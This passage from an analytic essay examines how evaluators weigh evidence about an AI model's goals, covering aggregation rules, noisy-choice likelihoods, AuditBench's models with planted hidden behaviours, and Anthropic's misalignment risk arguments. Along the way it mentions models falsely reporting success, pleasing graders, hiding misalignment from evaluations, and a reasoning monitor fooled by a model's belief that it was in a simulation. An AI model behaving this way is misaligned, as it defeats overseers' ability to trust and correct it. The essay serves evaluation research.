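Tests can also agree because they share an error that has nothing to do with good behaviour. Anthropic tried out automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Its verdict only repeated that reasoning, so the two were not separate modes of evidence in this case, though they may seem to be.

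### Splitting goals and counting tests

Goals are easy to split into more specific ones. "Pleasing the grader" could mean pleasing human reviewers or another AI model that marks the work, and "raising a score" could refer to any of several scores.

Splitting a hypothesis changed the Borda points in the earlier five-mode example, and here it decides the winner. Suppose we split G3 into two variants that tie on every test and take G3's old place in each ranking. The four places are now worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the tied variants share the points for their two places equally. G2 gets 5 points, each variant gets 4.5 and G1 gets 4, so G2 wins what was a three-way tie. Splitting G1 instead makes G3 win, and splitting G2 makes G1 win.

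Multiplying likelihoods avoids that problem, since the products for G1 and G2 do not depend on how anyone describes G3. But splitting G2 into two variants can change G2's own product. Suppose the variants start out equally probable and have these likelihoods.

| | Pleasing human reviewers | Pleasing an AI grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
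| Test 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.128 |

The averages are the figures for G2 in the original table. But the probability of all three results together is far below 0.128 under either variant, because the variant that explains test 1 well explains test 3 badly, and vice versa. The correct likelihood for G2 as a whole is the average of the two variants' products, 0.03, so G1 now ranks first with 0.05.

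The mistake was to treat the tests as independent under G2. They are independent under each variant, but not under a hypothesis that combines the variants, because a question to the user in test 1 suggests human reviewers, which makes the result of test 3 less likely. The same could be true of G1 and G3. I expect this problem to be common with goal hypotheses, since people usually state them in a few words. Where it occurs, a finer description is an improvement as well as an opportunity for manipulation.

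The number of tests is also open to choice. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, all of which involved exercises built by the same outside partner, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of the same exercise. Those runs could count as four pieces of evidence or as one. In the invented example, counting test 1 three times makes G1 win a majority vote, counting test 2 three times makes G2 win, and counting test 3 three times makes G3 win.

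### What a goal predicts

A likelihood is the probability that a model would do something *if it had a certain goal*. Repeated trials on the model show how often it does that thing, but they cannot by themselves establish this conditional probability.

Suppose that the model claims to have finished in 8 of 20 runs of test 2. If the goals predict rates of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, as in the table, this count favours G3 over G1 by 8 to 1, and over G2 by about 2,000 to 1. A single claim to have finished had favoured G2, so repeating the test was worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that the three predicted rates are correct. It also treats twenty runs of one prompt as twenty independent pieces of evidence about the goal, when an error in the predicted rate for that prompt would affect every run.

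A common way to get from a goal to a prediction is the *noisy-choice model*. It assumes that an agent usually takes the actions that serve its goal best, but makes mistakes, and makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. If $U_G(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent with goal $G$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$P(a \mid G) = \frac{e^{\beta U_G(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U_G(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. With two actions, the formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model that LMArena uses.

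The formula contains $\beta$ and the values only as a product. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the values have no unit until someone fixes $\beta$. The odds of choosing action $a$ over action $b$ are $e^{\beta(U_G(a) - U_G(b))}$, and doubling $\beta$ squares them. The table shows how the result of test 2 changes if the true $\beta$ differs from the one used for the original figures.

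| $\beta$ compared with the original | G1 | G2 | G3 | G2 over G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 16 to 1 |
| The same | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 to 1 |
| Half as large | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 2 to 1 |
| A quarter as large | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.4 to 1 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and only the strength changes. G1 overtakes G2 if $\beta$ for test 2 is less than 0.32 times the original and the other two tests are unchanged. This is the same threshold as for the exponent, but only because G1 and G2 happen to give exactly opposite odds in test 2. In general the two corrections differ, because $\beta$ is an exponent on odds, not likelihoods.

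If all three tests shared one unknown $\beta$, the developers would not need to know its value, because every positive value gives the order G2, G1, G3 in this example. They do need to know how $\beta$ compares across the tests, since it may differ between them. A model may choose almost perfectly in a short programming task but make many slips in a long negotiation, in which case its $\beta$ would be much higher in the programming task.

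Even if the developers know nothing about $\beta$, they have slightly more than a ranking. In test 3, the likelihood under G1 is 0.5 because both actions serve the user equally well, so it stays at 0.5 whatever $\beta$ is. The likelihood under G3 cannot exceed 1, so test 3 can never favour G3 over G1 by more than 2 to 1.

This all assumes that the values are right. To use the formula for G1, someone has to decide how much a user minds a false report of success compared with, say, an unnecessary question. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly, which a noisy language model does not do, and must generalise perfectly to new environments. The observer must see everything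 and be free to design the environments.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns in a footnote that many different attributions of beliefs can lead to identical predictions. For language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. In the PyPI incident, a harmless goal combined with a firm belief in a simulation predicts much the same actions as a reckless goal without that belief. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible result of every test so far, they tie on each test, and no amalgamation rule can fairly rank one above the other. The developers need a new test, such as a rerun with unmistakable signs that the situation is real.

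### Models with known goals

Developers can estimate likelihoods more directly by training some models to pursue G1, others G2 and others G3, running the same tests on all of them, and counting the results. If 8 of 10 models trained to please a grader falsely report success in test 2, that supports a likelihood of about 0.8 under G2, without any assumption about values or $\beta$. The figures for different tests are then comparable, because each is a frequency among models whose goals the developers know. Developers can create these known cases themselves, so they do not have to wait for the truth about past cases to emerge, as medical panels do.

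In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a collection of this kind by training 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Not all of these are goals, though a secret loyalty comes close. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of training the behaviour in and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The investigator did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

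The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which has a second AI model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58%. With summaries of conversations staged by Petri, an automatic auditing program, the rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with conversation alone, but the two approaches were good at different things.

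| | Conversation only | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal-welfare behaviour | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Found deference to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

For simplicity, we can assume that the investigator never reports either behaviour in a model that lacks it. With conversation only, it misses the animal-welfare behaviour in 4 of 64 runs, so not finding that behaviour counts against it by 16 to 1. It misses deference in 47 of 64 runs, so not finding deference counts against it by only 1.4 to 1. With the Petri summaries, the ratios are 2.4 to 1 for the animal-welfare behaviour and 2.8 to 1 for deference.

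The investigator is reliable about one hypothesis and unreliable about another. A single weight for each mode, such as an exponent or a value of $\beta$, cannot capture this difference, so each hypothesis needs its own likelihood. The real ratios would also be smaller, because an investigator that always submits ten guesses will sometimes name a behaviour that isn't there. Results from the models with other hidden behaviours could show how often that happens.

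It is less clear how far such figures apply to models whose goals nobody planted. In AuditBench, results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. A goal that arises by accident during ordinary training may resemble neither kind. Calibration on planted goals therefore gives a wide range of likelihoods, though that can be enough to settle some comparisons.

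### Weighing the evidence by judgement

In practice, people who assess the goals of advanced models mostly rely on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an unusually explicit case. One of its claims, supported by four lines of argument, is that Anthropic's most capable models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning harmful tendencies that appear across many situations.

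| Line of argument | Probability of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| Overall | Very unlikely |

These grades are on a common scale, but the overall grade is better than any of the four, so Anthropic has let the evidence accumulate rather than taken a median. That is right if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each line starts from even odds. Four independent lines then leave a probability of just under 2%, which fits "very unlikely".

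But a model able to hide its misalignment could make two of the four lines of evidence unreliable, both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones. If those two should count as one, the probability rises to about 7%. If all four shared a single flaw, it could be as high as 20%. Anthropic was aware that the lines might share a flaw, since it lists among its argument's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, but its verbal grades don't show how much it allowed for this.

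In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. Reviewers who see only a developer's report have to rely largely on its description of the tests, so they can't easily check whether two lines of argument share a flaw.

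An assessor can sometimes conclude that the risk is low without ranking the goal hypotheses. If a model could not cause a catastrophe whatever its goals were, the risk is low under every hypothesis, so the assessor does not need to resolve the conflict between the tests. Similarly, health officials do not need to rank the possible routes of transmission when one precaution works against all of them.

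That argument fails once models are capable enough, and then the ranking matters. Judgement can take account of what rankings leave out, but outsiders cannot easily check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research and not the goals of models, the evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of such an assessment learn the verdict but cannot weigh the evidence themselves. Assessors who must keep their evidence confidential could still publish a rough likelihood ratio for each line of argument and list the lines that depend on the same assumption. Readers could then check, as with the four lines above, whether counting two lines as one changes the verdict.
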